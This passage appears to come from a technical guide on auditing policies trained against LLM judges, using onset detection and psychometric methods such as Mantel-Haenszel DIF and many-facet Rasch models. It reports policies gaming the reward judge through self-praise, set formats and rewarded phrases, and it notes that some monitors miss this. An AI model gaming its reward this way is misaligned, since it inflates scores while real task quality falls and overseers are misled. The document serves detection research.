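| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was associated with success, meaning a rubric score above 0.5, in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 30% of successful responses contain the feature and 20% of the others do, the ratio is (0.30/0.70)/(0.20/0.80), or 1.7. Training on the rubric alone makes the feature more common if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1, in which case the bonus has to overcome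 the rubric's effect.

Across the six runs, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset (a rank correlation of −0.83). Wang, Hao and colleagues say this relation also held when they changed the size of the bonus, but their figures contradict this. They repeated two runs, the three-part format on VerInstruct and the particular words on HealthBench. The format always took hold later, yet its odds ratio was higher with a bonus of 0.3 (0.88 against 0.79) and with a bonus of 1.0 (0.95 against 0.87). The odds ratio also does not reflect how often the policy writes the feature. On the evidence of six runs, it is a plausible partial explanation of when onset occurs.

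After onset, how quickly a feature spread depended more on how hard it was to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the policy produced three of them at least 95% of the time and the format 66% of the time. Those three spread quickly, but the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, whatever the size of the bonus.

Onset dates from single runs need wide margins of error. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of all sampled responses exploit the reward. They trained each of eight coding recipes ten times, and when they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of the other five, the average error was 24%. If judge-scored training varies as much, the order of the runs at steps 68 and 91 could easily be due to chance, though their distance from step 478 probably isn't. The two definitions would also give different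 dates for the same run, so an auditor should choose one before looking at the results.

The policies that exploited the judge did worse on tests of the tasks they had trained for. The medical policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for the one trained without it. On the instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 23.7 and 33.3. But a developer who relied on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of responses, would have preferred the self-praising instruction-following policy, which scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without the bonus.

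### Detectors that read the training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find the onset without seeing the separate scores. Their agent, RHDA, received the prompts, rubrics, responses, step numbers and total rewards. It compared early and late responses, proposed a feature that the policy might be exploiting, counted that feature at different steps, and narrowed down when it began spreading. The last column of the table shows the estimates from the better of two versions. These missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the feature spread slowly and the range covers 142 steps. The estimate fell within the range in four of the six runs and missed it by 5 and 6 steps in the other two. Analyzing one run cost about five cents.

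Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did worse than RHDA with each of four underlying models, and its average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three responses and their reasoning at each of 16 steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards did not help. The comparison somewhat favours RHDA because its tools included checks for known kinds of exploitation, and the other detectors had no such checks.

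RHDA sometimes found the right step but the wrong cause. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, one version of RHDA identified longer responses as the cause and the other identified self-praise, although both cited the rewarded phrase as evidence. An auditor should read the responses around the reported onset before accepting the explanation.

All the scored runs contained exploitation. Neither the main results nor the appendices include tests of the detectors on the two runs in which the policy ignored the bonus, or on the runs trained without one, so the false alarm rate is unknown. For example, if one run in five involves exploitation, and a detector catches every case but also flags 30% of the healthy runs, 55% of its alarms will be false.

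Some alarms came long before the reference onset. In the HealthBench self-praise run, one version of Claude Code reported an onset about 300 steps early, at step 158, and cited an increase in response length. In the format run, another version reported an onset at step 121 instead of 301 and cited formatting that padded the responses. These may be false alarms, but the reference onset covers only the bias that the experimenters added. The rubric judge may also have been biased toward length or formatting, and the policy may have begun to exploit that bias. Two of the researchers compared the rubric scores with their own at 24 steps and found an average error of 0.095 on a scale of 0 to 1, which could include such a bias.

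Before using a log-reading detector, an auditor can run it on healthy logs, such as those from a policy trained with an answer key as the reward. The auditor can also shuffle the step numbers of the log under investigation, so that every step mixes early and late responses. If the detector still reports a definite onset, it is finding patterns unrelated to training.

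## Finding the criteria scored too generously, using differential item functioning

The gap between judge and panel and the exploitation rate measure how much unsupported credit the training judge gives and when it begins, but both combine all the criteria. To repair the rubric or the judge, a developer needs to know which criteria receive that credit. A criterion's credit rate also rises when the policy learns to meet it, so the criteria with the largest rises during training aren't necessarily the ones scored too generously.

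Exam boards face the same problem with individual questions, and deal with it by comparing pupils from different groups who have the same overall mark. If their chances of answering a question correctly still differ, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF). Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, describe this matching as the need to "compare the comparable".

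In an audit, the two groups are the starting policy's responses and the trained policy's, and the panel's estimate of a response's quality replaces the overall mark. A criterion shows DIF when the training judge credits it more often, or less often, in the trained policy's responses than in starting responses of equal quality. (Testers call the two groups "reference" and "focal". The starting policy is the reference group here, which has nothing to do with the reference panel.)

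No published study appears to have used differential item functioning on a policy trained against a judge. The studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues collected the kind of data it needs, since their training judges and stronger judges marked the same responses criterion by criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fitted a related model to seven judges, but it compared versions of the judge's prompt (with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms) on fixed responses. The evidence for the method therefore comes from tests of people and comparisons of finished models.

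### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, proposed a way to detect DIF that came from medical statistics and is still among the most widely used. The auditor sorts the responses into levels of quality. At each level, a and b are the numbers of starting responses that the judge credits and does not credit, c and d are the same numbers for the trained policy, and n is the total of all four. Then

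odds ratio = sum of (a × d / n) over all levels / sum of (b × c / n) over all levels

A ratio of 1 means that the judge treats responses of equal quality alike. Below 1, the judge favours the trained policy. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, converts the ratio to a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

With the groups in this order, a positive delta means the judge scores the trained policy more generously. Here are two invented criteria, with 200 responses from each policy. Each cell gives the number of responses credited, then the number not credited.

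| Criterion | Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | 20 / 80 | 50 / 50 |
| First | High | 70 / 30 | 85 / 15 |
| Second | Low | 30 / 120 | 10 / 40 |
| Second | High | 35 / 15 | 105 / 45 |

For the first criterion, the odds ratio is

(20 × 50/200 + 70 × 15/200) / (80 × 50/200 + 30 × 85/200) = 10.25/32.75 = 0.313

and delta is +2.73. At equal quality, a trained response has about 3.2 times the odds of getting credit.

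On the second criterion, the judge credits 20% of low-quality responses and 70% of high-quality ones, whichever policy wrote them. Only the mix of responses has changed, from 150 low-quality and 50 high-quality to 50 low-quality and 150 high-quality. The odds ratio is therefore 1 and delta is 0. But the raw credit rate rises from 32.5% to 57.5%, which is more than the rise from 45% to 67.5% on the first criterion. A developer who compared only raw rates would therefore try to repair the second criterion first, even though it works correctly.

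### How large is large?

ETS sorts differential item functioning (DIF) into three classes by size and statistical significance. The research note *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* gives the size thresholds in logits, and one logit is 2.35 delta units.

| Class | Size of delta, ignoring its sign | Significance rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or any size that fails the rule for B | None |
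| B, moderate | At least 1 | Significantly different from 0 |
| C, large | At least 1.5 | Significantly greater than 1 |

A criterion that meets both rules belongs in class C. If the judge credits half of the starting responses at some level of quality, class B begins where it credits about 60% of equally good trained responses, and class C where it credits about 65%. The first invented criterion has a delta of 2.73 with a standard error of about 0.56, so it is three standard errors above 1 and well inside class C.

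In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) tested the cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 on simulated exams under 1,008 combinations of conditions and kept them. The Mantel-Haenszel method correctly classified 83% of the truly large effects but only 41% of the moderate ones. With samples of 100 or 200, the test wrongly flagged about 5% of the unaffected questions, the rate expected at a 5% significance level. Most of these false flags looked large because only a large estimate reaches significance in a small sample.

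The stricter rule for class C, which compares delta with 1 instead of 0, guards against such accidents but misses real cases. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that this rule often has a low detection rate even in large samples, so an auditor looking for exploitation should also read the responses behind B flags.

Dorans and Holland describe a companion measure, standardization, which uses percentage points and is easier to explain to a developer than delta. At each level of quality, the auditor subtracts the starting policy's credit rate from the trained policy's, then averages the differences, weighting each level by its number of trained responses. The first criterion's differences are +30 points at low quality and +15 at high quality, for a weighted average of 22.5. If criteria like it carried a tenth of the rubric's weight,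 the extra generosity would add about 0.02 to the training judge's mean score. For a version based on logistic regression, Cichrová and colleagues classify DIF as moderate from 8.4 points and large from 11.6.

### Generosity that depends on quality

The Mantel-Haenszel ratio assumes that the judge's generosity is about the same, in logits, at every level of quality. Logistic regression can check this. It predicts the logarithm of the odds that the judge credits a criterion:

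log-odds of credit = β₀ + β₁ × quality + β₂ × group + β₃ × quality × group

Group is 0 for the starting policy and 1 for the trained one. The auditor first fits the equation with quality alone, then adds the group term, then the last term. If the group term improves the fit significantly, the judge favours one policy by a constant amount, which is uniform DIF. 2.35 × β₂ is then a delta, and the same size classes apply. If the last term improves the fit further, that amount varies with quality, which is non-uniform DIF.

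For the first criterion, training raised the log-odds of credit by 1.39 at low quality and 0.89 at high quality. The difference of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.48, so uniform DIF describes the data well enough.

Now suppose that the judge credits 20 of 100 poor responses and 80 of 100 good ones from the starting policy, but 40 of 100 and 60 of 100 from the trained policy. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 1, because the increase among poor responses cancels the decrease among good ones. Logistic regression shows a rise of 0.98 logits at low quality and an equal fall at high quality, and the two changes differ by more than four standard errors. The gap between the credit rates for good and poor responses shrinks from 60 percentage points to 20. GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so this change could do more damage than an equal increase in credit for every response.

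Non-uniform DIF takes more data to find. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, the logistic test missed 47% of the affected questions, and they advise against measuring the size of the effect with samples under 500. They also revised the cut-offs for a popular measure of effect size, the increase in R² (roughly, the share of variation that the equation explains) when the group terms are added. The customary cut-offs of 0.035 and 0.07 classified only 9% of non-uniform cases correctly. New cut-offs of 0.002 and 0.008 raised that to 42%, which is still poor.

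### Why the judge's own total makes a bad match

Exam boards usually match pupils on their total score in the same test. The equivalent here would be the training judge's total for each response, which needs no extra scoring because the judge has already scored everything. But exploiting the judge's quirks inflates that total too.

The judge's verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish general generosity from real improvement. If the judge becomes 0.5 logits more generous to the trained policy on every criterion, an analysis that matches on the judge's total score finds no DIF under the Rasch model. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem in a tutorial on DIF. If the judge became more generous on every criterion but one, the analysis would flag that one, with a delta of about −1.2, as if the judge had become too harsh on it.

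Halo makes rubric judges prone to such general inflation when they mark all the criteria in one call, as Yang and colleagues' judge does.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) gave a chemistry test and a university entrance exam to six chatbots, 20 times each, and matched each chatbot answer sheet with those of students who had similar scores on the remaining questions. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions, eight in one direction and nine in the other, and 29 of the 40 exam questions, split 15 to 14. Matching on the test's own score pushes the flags towards an even split, because a group that does better than its total predicts on some questions has to do worse on others. The flags can therefore show which questions suit chatbots better than the rest do, but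 not whether the test as a whole favours chatbots.

### When purification removes the wrong criteria

Test developers use purification to try to clean a contaminated total score. ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes the questions with high DIF values from the matching score, and repeats the analysis with the cleaner score. Some programs continue until two successive rounds flag the same questions. Zwick's review found that purification improves detection when the DIF runs mostly in one direction, but can reduce detection when the directions are balanced. It found purification advisable when the pattern is unknown.

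Purification needs most of the criteria to be sound, even when the DIF runs in one direction, as it usually will with a trained policy. For example, if exploitation makes seven of ten otherwise equally difficult criteria 1 logit easier for the trained policy, a large sample that follows the Rasch model gives the following deltas.

| Matching variable | Seven inflated criteria | Three sound criteria |
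|---|---|---|
| True quality | +2.35 | 0 |
| Judge's total on all ten | About +0.8 | About −1.8 |
| Judge's total after purification | 0 | −2.35 |

The first round puts the inflated criteria in class A and the sound ones in class C. Purification then removes the sound criteria from the total. The second round repeats the mistake with larger values, and further rounds would not change the classification.

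The match must therefore not use the scores under suspicion. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, examined whether the scoring of spoken answers favoured speakers of some native languages. They matched pupils on listening, reading and writing, so that bias in the speaking scores could not affect the match. For the same reason, an auditor should match on the panel's score for all the rubric's criteria except the one being tested.

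Matching on the panel's scores reveals the general inflation that internal matching hides, provided the panel doesn't share it. If the panel also overrates the trained policy, the policy's responses are paired with responses from the starting policy that are actually better, and the estimated DIF is too small. The many-facet model in the next section directly measures how much more lenient a judge becomes across all criteria.

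### A noisy match turns improvement into DIF

Even an unbiased panel makes random errors, and when the policy has improved, those errors make DIF appear where none exists. The judge scores the second criterion fairly, but suppose the panel assigns one response in five to the wrong quality level.

| Quality according to the panel | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31 / 99 | 29 / 41 |
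| High | 34 / 36 | 86 / 44 |

The odds ratio falls from 1 to 0.46, and delta rises from 0 to +1.81. The trained policy wrote more good responses, so the panel wrongly placed more of them in the "low" group. They make up 43% of that group for the trained policy but only 8% for the starting policy, and the judge rightly credits them more often than the other responses in the group.

This false flag falls in class B because, with a standard error of 0.52, it is not quite significantly greater than 1. With twice as many responses in the same proportions, it would reach class C. Collecting more responses doesn't correct the mistake, and makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

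Exam boards have less trouble with this because a total over dozens of questions is fairly reliable. *Performance of the Mantel-Haenszel Statistic and the Standardized Difference in Proportions Correct*, a simulation study from the testing organisation ACT, concluded that differences between the groups' ability distributions may not seriously hinder detection of true DIF when the test is, on average, free of DIF. But Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* lists test length and the difference between the groups' averages among the factors that affect the rate of false flags. A panel's score on a ten-criterion rubric is like the total from a very short test.

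Averaging several panel judges and using more than two levels of quality both help. Another DIF method, SIBTEST, adjusts for unequal groups by replacing the raw averages at each level with regression estimates. However, Cichrová and colleagues found its measure of DIF size unreliable in samples of 200 or fewer.

A placebo test can show how serious the problem is. Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students, 50 times for each test, and counted how often each question was still flagged. An auditor could compare two random halves of the starting policy's responses. This would detect unstable criteria but miss the error in the table, because random halves have the same average quality. A stricter placebo test uses human labels or answer keys to draw one group of mostly poor starting responses and one of mostly good ones. Both groups come from the same policy,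 so a large delta suggests that the matching variable is causing the error.

### Real improvement on one kind of criterion

Quality has several parts, and training may improve some more than others. If a medical policy learns to state the correct dose but otherwise stays the same, the criteria about doses will show DIF even when the panel measures overall quality perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes.

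Something similar may explain the flags in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined how 81 language models responded to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse, with two language models as judges. When it matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on a single refusal score, 13 prompts showed DIF. When it matched them separately on direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one flag remained.

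One explanation is that the single score combined different abilities. Whether a model reproduces copyrighted text, for instance, depends partly on what it memorised in training. But Stewart and colleagues point out that each narrower score comes from the same prompts being tested, so it may absorb a real difference between the developers. The drop from 13 flags to one therefore doesn't prove that the 13 were spurious.

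A more direct check on a judge is to run the analysis on two sets of verdicts about the same responses. Kwako and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to reproduce human scores of spoken answers from 15,000 American pupils, then ran the analysis on both sets of scores. Among equally proficient pupils in grades 9 to 12, the human scores differed by native language by an average of 0.196 standard deviations, and BERT's differed by 0.025 more. An analysis of BERT's scores alone would have found a difference of about 0.22 without showing that nearly all of it was already in the human scores.

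The auditor can do the same with the verdicts of the training judge and the panel, using the same match for both. Suppose the first invented criterion has a delta of +2.73 in the training judge's verdicts and +0.40 in the panel's. The policy's real progress on that criterion could account for the 0.40, leaving 2.33 to attribute to the training judge. If the panel's delta were +2.60 instead, the developer would have little reason to attribute the shift to the training judge in particular, though both might be making the same error.

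### Pooling criteria that belong to one prompt

Most rubric criteria apply to a single prompt, whereas thousands of pupils answer the same exam question. With one response per prompt at each checkpoint, such a criterion has only two verdicts, one before training and one after, which is too few for any statistic to be much use.

The auditor therefore has to pool criteria of the same type. If the 300 prompts in the invented audit have ten criteria each, sorting the 3,000 criteria into 15 equal types gives 200 verdicts per type for each policy, as in the worked examples. The types could follow the errors Mahmoud and colleagues found, with separate types for compound requirements, criteria that require an explicit statement, and criteria that require a particular claim. The auditor can divide these further by subject matter. The auditor should assign types from the wording of the criteria before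 seeing any verdicts, because types chosen afterwards can make chance differences look systematic.

Criteria that describe faults need their own types, because a generous judge overlooks the fault and marks the criterion as absent, which makes the delta negative.

Pooling a type's criteria understates the problem if the judge is too generous on half of them and fair on the rest. Pooling can also distort the comparison between policies, because the mix of prompts can differ at the same level of quality. After training, for example, the responses still at the low level may come mostly from the hardest prompts, whose criteria are harder to meet. An auditor with several responses per prompt can allow for this by giving each criterion its own β₀ in the logistic regression. Verdicts on the same response are not independent, so the confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts,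 as they do for the gap.

### Correcting for many tests

With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag is 54%. Testing all 3,000 criteria separately would produce about 150 false flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of school tests from ACT, warns that many of the flags could be false when the share of flagged questions is near 5%.

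The simplest correction limits the chance of any false flag to 5%. It divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 15 types would need a p-value below 0.0033. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, limiting the expected share of flags that are false to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/15, and flags that type and every type before it.

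The correction can change a study's conclusions. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of BERT's scoring, ran 14 tests for DIF by gender and home language on one speaking question. Five had p-values below 0.05, but none survived the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The smallest was 0.0025, against a corrected threshold of 0.0018. The later study, which also included longer answers and older pupils, found moderate DIF by native language, so the earlier result did not prove that the scoring was fair.

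Stewart and colleagues set their threshold by simulation, which suits statistics whose distribution is uncertain. They generated 5,000 datasets with no DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged only prompts whose statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of those maxima. For a policy audit, the simulated data should keep the panel's error rate and the real difference in quality between checkpoints. Otherwise the threshold won't account for the false DIF that a noisy match creates.

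### Using the flags

The auditor should first check the direction of each flag against the raw counts, because programs differ in which group they put in the numerator of the odds ratio. In Zeinfeld and colleagues' results, question 6 of the chemistry test favours chatbots according to the Mantel-Haenszel method but students according to logistic regression. Since 92% of the students and 48% of the chatbots got it right, the logistic regression result is more plausible. In a training audit, the same error would lead the developer to make the judge more lenient where it is already too generous.

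The next step is to read some of the trained policy's responses that the judge credited and the panel did not. A flag shows which criterion the judge now treats differently, but not which feature of the responses caused the change. Testing whether a particular feature is responsible requires edited responses, which a later section covers.

A developer may also want to drop the flagged types and recalculate the scores, but this can change the order of models with close scores. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured DIF between families of language models on five benchmarks and kept the half of the questions with the least DIF. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped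 places, compared with 11% to 25% when Zheng and Yang kept random questions of similar content and difficulty. On the fifth, the low-DIF questions reversed no more pairs than random ones did.

A developer choosing between two checkpoints whose scores differ by a point should run the same comparison. If dropping the flagged types of criteria reverses the checkpoints' order, and dropping random sets of criteria with the same total weight rarely does, the higher-scoring checkpoint probably led because of the flagged criteria.

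## Measuring the judge's growing leniency with a many-facet rater model

Differential item functioning identifies the criteria that the training judge credits too readily. An auditor also needs to measure general changes in leniency, because a judge can become more generous on every criterion at once. Language testers measure examiners' severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) defines a facet as anything in the measurement situation that affects scores systematically, such as the pupil, the task or the rater. In an audit of a trained policy, the facets are the responses, the criteria and the judges.

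### The model term by term

For a criterion that a judge marks as met or unmet, the model is

log-odds of credit = quality of the response − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the judge

with every term in logits. Suppose a response has a quality of 1.0, a criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and a judge has a severity of 0.3. The log-odds are 0.2, so the judge credits the criterion 55% of the time. A judge 0.6 logits more lenient would credit it 69% of the time. Because the terms only add, the model assumes that a harsh judge is equally harsh, in logits, on every response and every criterion.

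Some rubrics use grades, and the model then describes each step up the scale:

log(chance of grade k / chance of grade k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold k

The threshold for grade k is the difficulty of moving up to k from the grade below. A scale from 0 to 3 has three thresholds, which should increase with the grade. If the threshold for a 3 is lower than the threshold for a 2, there is no level of quality at which 2 is the most likely grade, and the rubric would probably work better without grade 2. A yes-or-no criterion has only one threshold, which can't be separated from the criterion's difficulty.

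Winsteps, which publishes the Facets program for fitting the model, points out in its *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* that a judge's total score holds all the information about that judge's severity. When every judge scores every response, the model therefore ranks the judges in the same order as their plain averages. The model is more useful when some scores are missing. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, notes that if judges skip systems made by their own vendor, each system faces a different set of judges, and its rank depends partly on which judges skipped it. A version of the model with only systems and judges as facets corrects for this. An auditor would have the same problem if a hosted panel judge became unavailable halfway through the scoring.

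### A term for each judge at each checkpoint

To study training, the auditor adds one more term:

log-odds of credit = quality − difficulty − severity + extra leniency of this judge at this checkpoint

The rater model sets the judge's extra leniency to zero at step 0 and lets it vary afterwards. Testers call this kind of effect differential rater functioning, where a judge is more lenient or more severe towards one group of responses than its general severity predicts. The extra leniency can grow even if the judge's weights never change, because later responses contain more of what the judge overrates.

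Like the double subtraction in the crossed design, this term excludes real improvement, which the model attributes to quality, and constant harshness, which it attributes to severity. It measures only the generosity towards late responses that a judge does not share with the other judges. Training reinforces the errors of the judge that supplies the reward, so if that judge's term grows while the panel's terms stay near zero, exploitation is the natural explanation. The main alternative is that the policy has improved in a way that only the training judge recognises.

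The panel's terms show how much the changes in judges' scores differ when no policy is being trained against those judges. Suppose that between steps 0 and 400 the three panel judges' scores rise by 0.14, 0.23 and 0.35 logits. The average rise is 0.24, and no panel judge is more than 0.11 from it. If the training judge's rise is 0.61 above that average, ordinary disagreement between judges is unlikely to explain the gap, though three judges give only a rough idea of how large ordinary disagreement is.

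### The invented run in logits

The simplest estimate converts each average score to a logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), and subtracts.

| Step | Training judge | Panel | Training judge's extra leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 160 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 240 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 320 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

The step-400 averages of 0.70 and 0.56 convert to 0.85 and 0.24 logits. The difference of 0.61 means the odds of credit from the training judge have grown 1.8 times as much as the odds from the panel.

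This calculation treats all the criteria as equally difficult, which makes the result too small. Suppose half the criteria are 2 logits easier than average and half are 2 logits harder, so that at step 0 each judge credits 88% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones. Because the easy ones have little room to rise, the training judge has to become 1.69 logits more generous on every criterion to bring its average to 0.70. The panel has to become 0.56 logits more generous to bring its average to 0.56. The difference is 1.13 logits instead of 0.61. The calculation also ignores the criteria's weights, treats the panel as a single judge and gives no margin of error.

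A property of the Rasch model allows a better estimate without special software. Take one criterion on one response, and suppose that only one of two judges credits it. The odds that it is the training judge and not the panel judge depend only on the difference in leniency between them. Quality and difficulty cancel. The auditor can therefore count disagreements:

difference in leniency = ln(criteria that only the training judge credits / criteria that only the panel judge credits)

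The invented audit has 3,000 criteria at each checkpoint. Suppose that at step 0 each judge credits 240 that the other rejects, so the difference in leniency is zero. At step 400, the training judge alone credits 600 and the panel judge alone credits 180. These counts match the 0.14 gap in average scores if the criteria have equal weights, and they give a difference in leniency of ln(600/180), or 1.20 logits. To get a margin of error, the auditor resamples whole prompts and repeats the count.

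### What the auditor has to hold fixed

Adding 1 logit to both the quality of every response and the severity of every judge leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The verdicts therefore determine only the differences between judges, and the auditor has to fix the zero point by assumption. Most programs set the average severity to zero.

Setting the average severity to zero makes each judge's figure depend on the others. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had ten language models and two people score 120 Chinese essays by 30 American college students. Gemini 2.0 was the harshest rater, at 1.25, and ChatGPT 3.5 was the most lenient model, at −0.37. They treated severities above 0.3 or below −0.3 as worth attention, so ChatGPT 3.5 counted as lenient. If Gemini 2.0 were removed, the other severities would each rise by about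 0.11 to restore the zero average. ChatGPT 3.5 would then be at −0.26 and no longer count as lenient, even though the scores it gave would be the same.

In a training audit, the auditor needs such an assumption at every checkpoint. Three possible choices give these results for step 400 of the invented run, in logits:

| Held constant | Rise in quality | Training judge's extra leniency | Each panel judge's extra leniency |
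|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average leniency | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Average leniency of all four judges | 0.39 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Training judge's leniency | 0.85 | 0 | −0.61 |

All three rows describe the same verdicts equally well. The middle row resembles a program's default, but it misleads here because it counts part of the exploitation as quality and makes the panel appear to have become harsher. An auditor looking for exploitation should hold the panel's average constant, as in the top row, and state this in the results.

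The model adds any leniency that all four judges share to its estimate of the rise in quality, so no row can show it separately. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which tested 15 judges, concludes that separating bias from quality using comparisons alone depends on an assumption rather than on the data. It recommends trusted anchors, or a paired design that supplies the missing information.

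A trusted anchor here is a response whose quality the auditor knows from another source, such as an answer key. (The anchor sets used to detect judge drift do not need known quality.) Trusted anchors must come from the late checkpoints as well as step 0, because the auditor is testing whether the judges overrate the late responses. The judges must also be able to tell good anchors from bad ones. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) checked this with answers known to be right or wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, judges without the answer key gave the right answers 3.91 on average and the wrong ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap roughly doubled. The paper's warning applies to any rater model: the software can settle on stable estimates even when the scale is a poor measure of quality.

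Rubrics written for single prompts create another ambiguity. No response to one prompt is scored on another prompt's criteria, so a prompt with good responses and hard criteria can get the same scores as one with poor responses and easy criteria. Setting the average difficulty of the criteria to zero within each prompt solves the technical problem, but it means that quality can't be compared between prompts. The estimate of extra leniency is unaffected because it comes from comparing judges on the same prompts.

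The auditor should not add a separate term for the checkpoint. Each response belongs to one checkpoint, so the term would account for the same variation as the average quality of that checkpoint's responses. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) analysed people's ratings of news summaries from 19 sources. They could not estimate a model with the source as a facet, probably because of this problem, and fitted each source separately.

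### False changes near the ends of the scale

Raw scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a fixed difference in leniency produces a different gap at different levels of quality. This is what happens with a judge that is always 1 logit more lenient than the panel:

| Panel credits | Lenient judge credits | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 8 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

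Suppose a policy starts very weak on a set of hard prompts and improves until the panel credits half the criteria. The gap triples even though the judge is exactly as lenient as before, so the change looks like exploitation. If the policy then improves to 90%, the gap shrinks, and real exploitation during that period could go unnoticed. The invented run mostly avoids this problem because both averages stay between 0.50 and 0.70, but a developer who breaks the results down by difficulty will have some groups with averages near 0 or 1.

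*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) demonstrated the effect in simulations of audits that test whether two attributes together change a language model's answers by more than the sum of their separate effects. The simulations started with scores in which the effects only added, then rounded each score to the nearest permitted answer and cut off anything beyond the ends of the scale. A test for interactions that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time exceeded that rate in 19 of 20 settings. The test was sound, but rounding and cutting off had created interactions in the answers that did not exist in the underlying scores. A judge-by-checkpoint effect is also an interaction, so an audit based on raw scores can produce a false one in the same way.

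*CoMPASS* (2026) shows this problem with real judges. The benchmark measures whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment by comparing their scores in test conversations and ordinary control conversations. One judge gave the control conversations an average of 0.29 and the other gave them 1.21, because the second judge rarely used the lowest score, 0. Of 24 comparisons, 1 was negative with the first judge and 8 were negative with the second. The reversals were concentrated in the Claude models, which had the lowest control scores from the first judge and so had the most room to rise under a judge that avoids 0. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically (a correlation of 0.98). A rater model with one set of thresholds for all judges would not correct this, because the second judge uses one grade differently rather than being harsher throughout. The model needs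 separate thresholds for each judge, as in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's version.

Logits can also make a judge's leniency appear to change when its error rates have not. The judge in the earlier example always credits 20% of the unmet criteria and misses 10% of the met ones. When the share of criteria actually met rises from 50% to 70%, its score rises from 0.55 to 0.69. Compared with the true shares, it goes from 0.20 logits too lenient to 0.05 logits too harsh. It is therefore useful for an auditor to report both scales. In the invented run, the gap grows on both, so the choice of scale cannot explain the growth. If a gap grows on only one scale, the result depends on an assumption about how the judge makes mistakes.

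### What fit statistics can and cannot show

After fitting the model, the auditor compares each verdict with the model's prediction. The residual is the verdict, 1 or 0, minus the predicted chance of credit, p. Two statistics summarise a judge's residuals:

outfit = average of residual² / (p(1 − p))

infit = sum of residual² / sum of p(1 − p)

Infit and outfit should both be near 1 if the model describes the judge well. Outfit is very sensitive to rare surprises. Suppose a judge denies credit on a criterion where the model gave credit a 98% chance, and its other 99 verdicts vary exactly as much as the model predicts, each with a p(1 − p) of about 0.2. That one denial raises outfit to 1.48 but infit to only 1.05.

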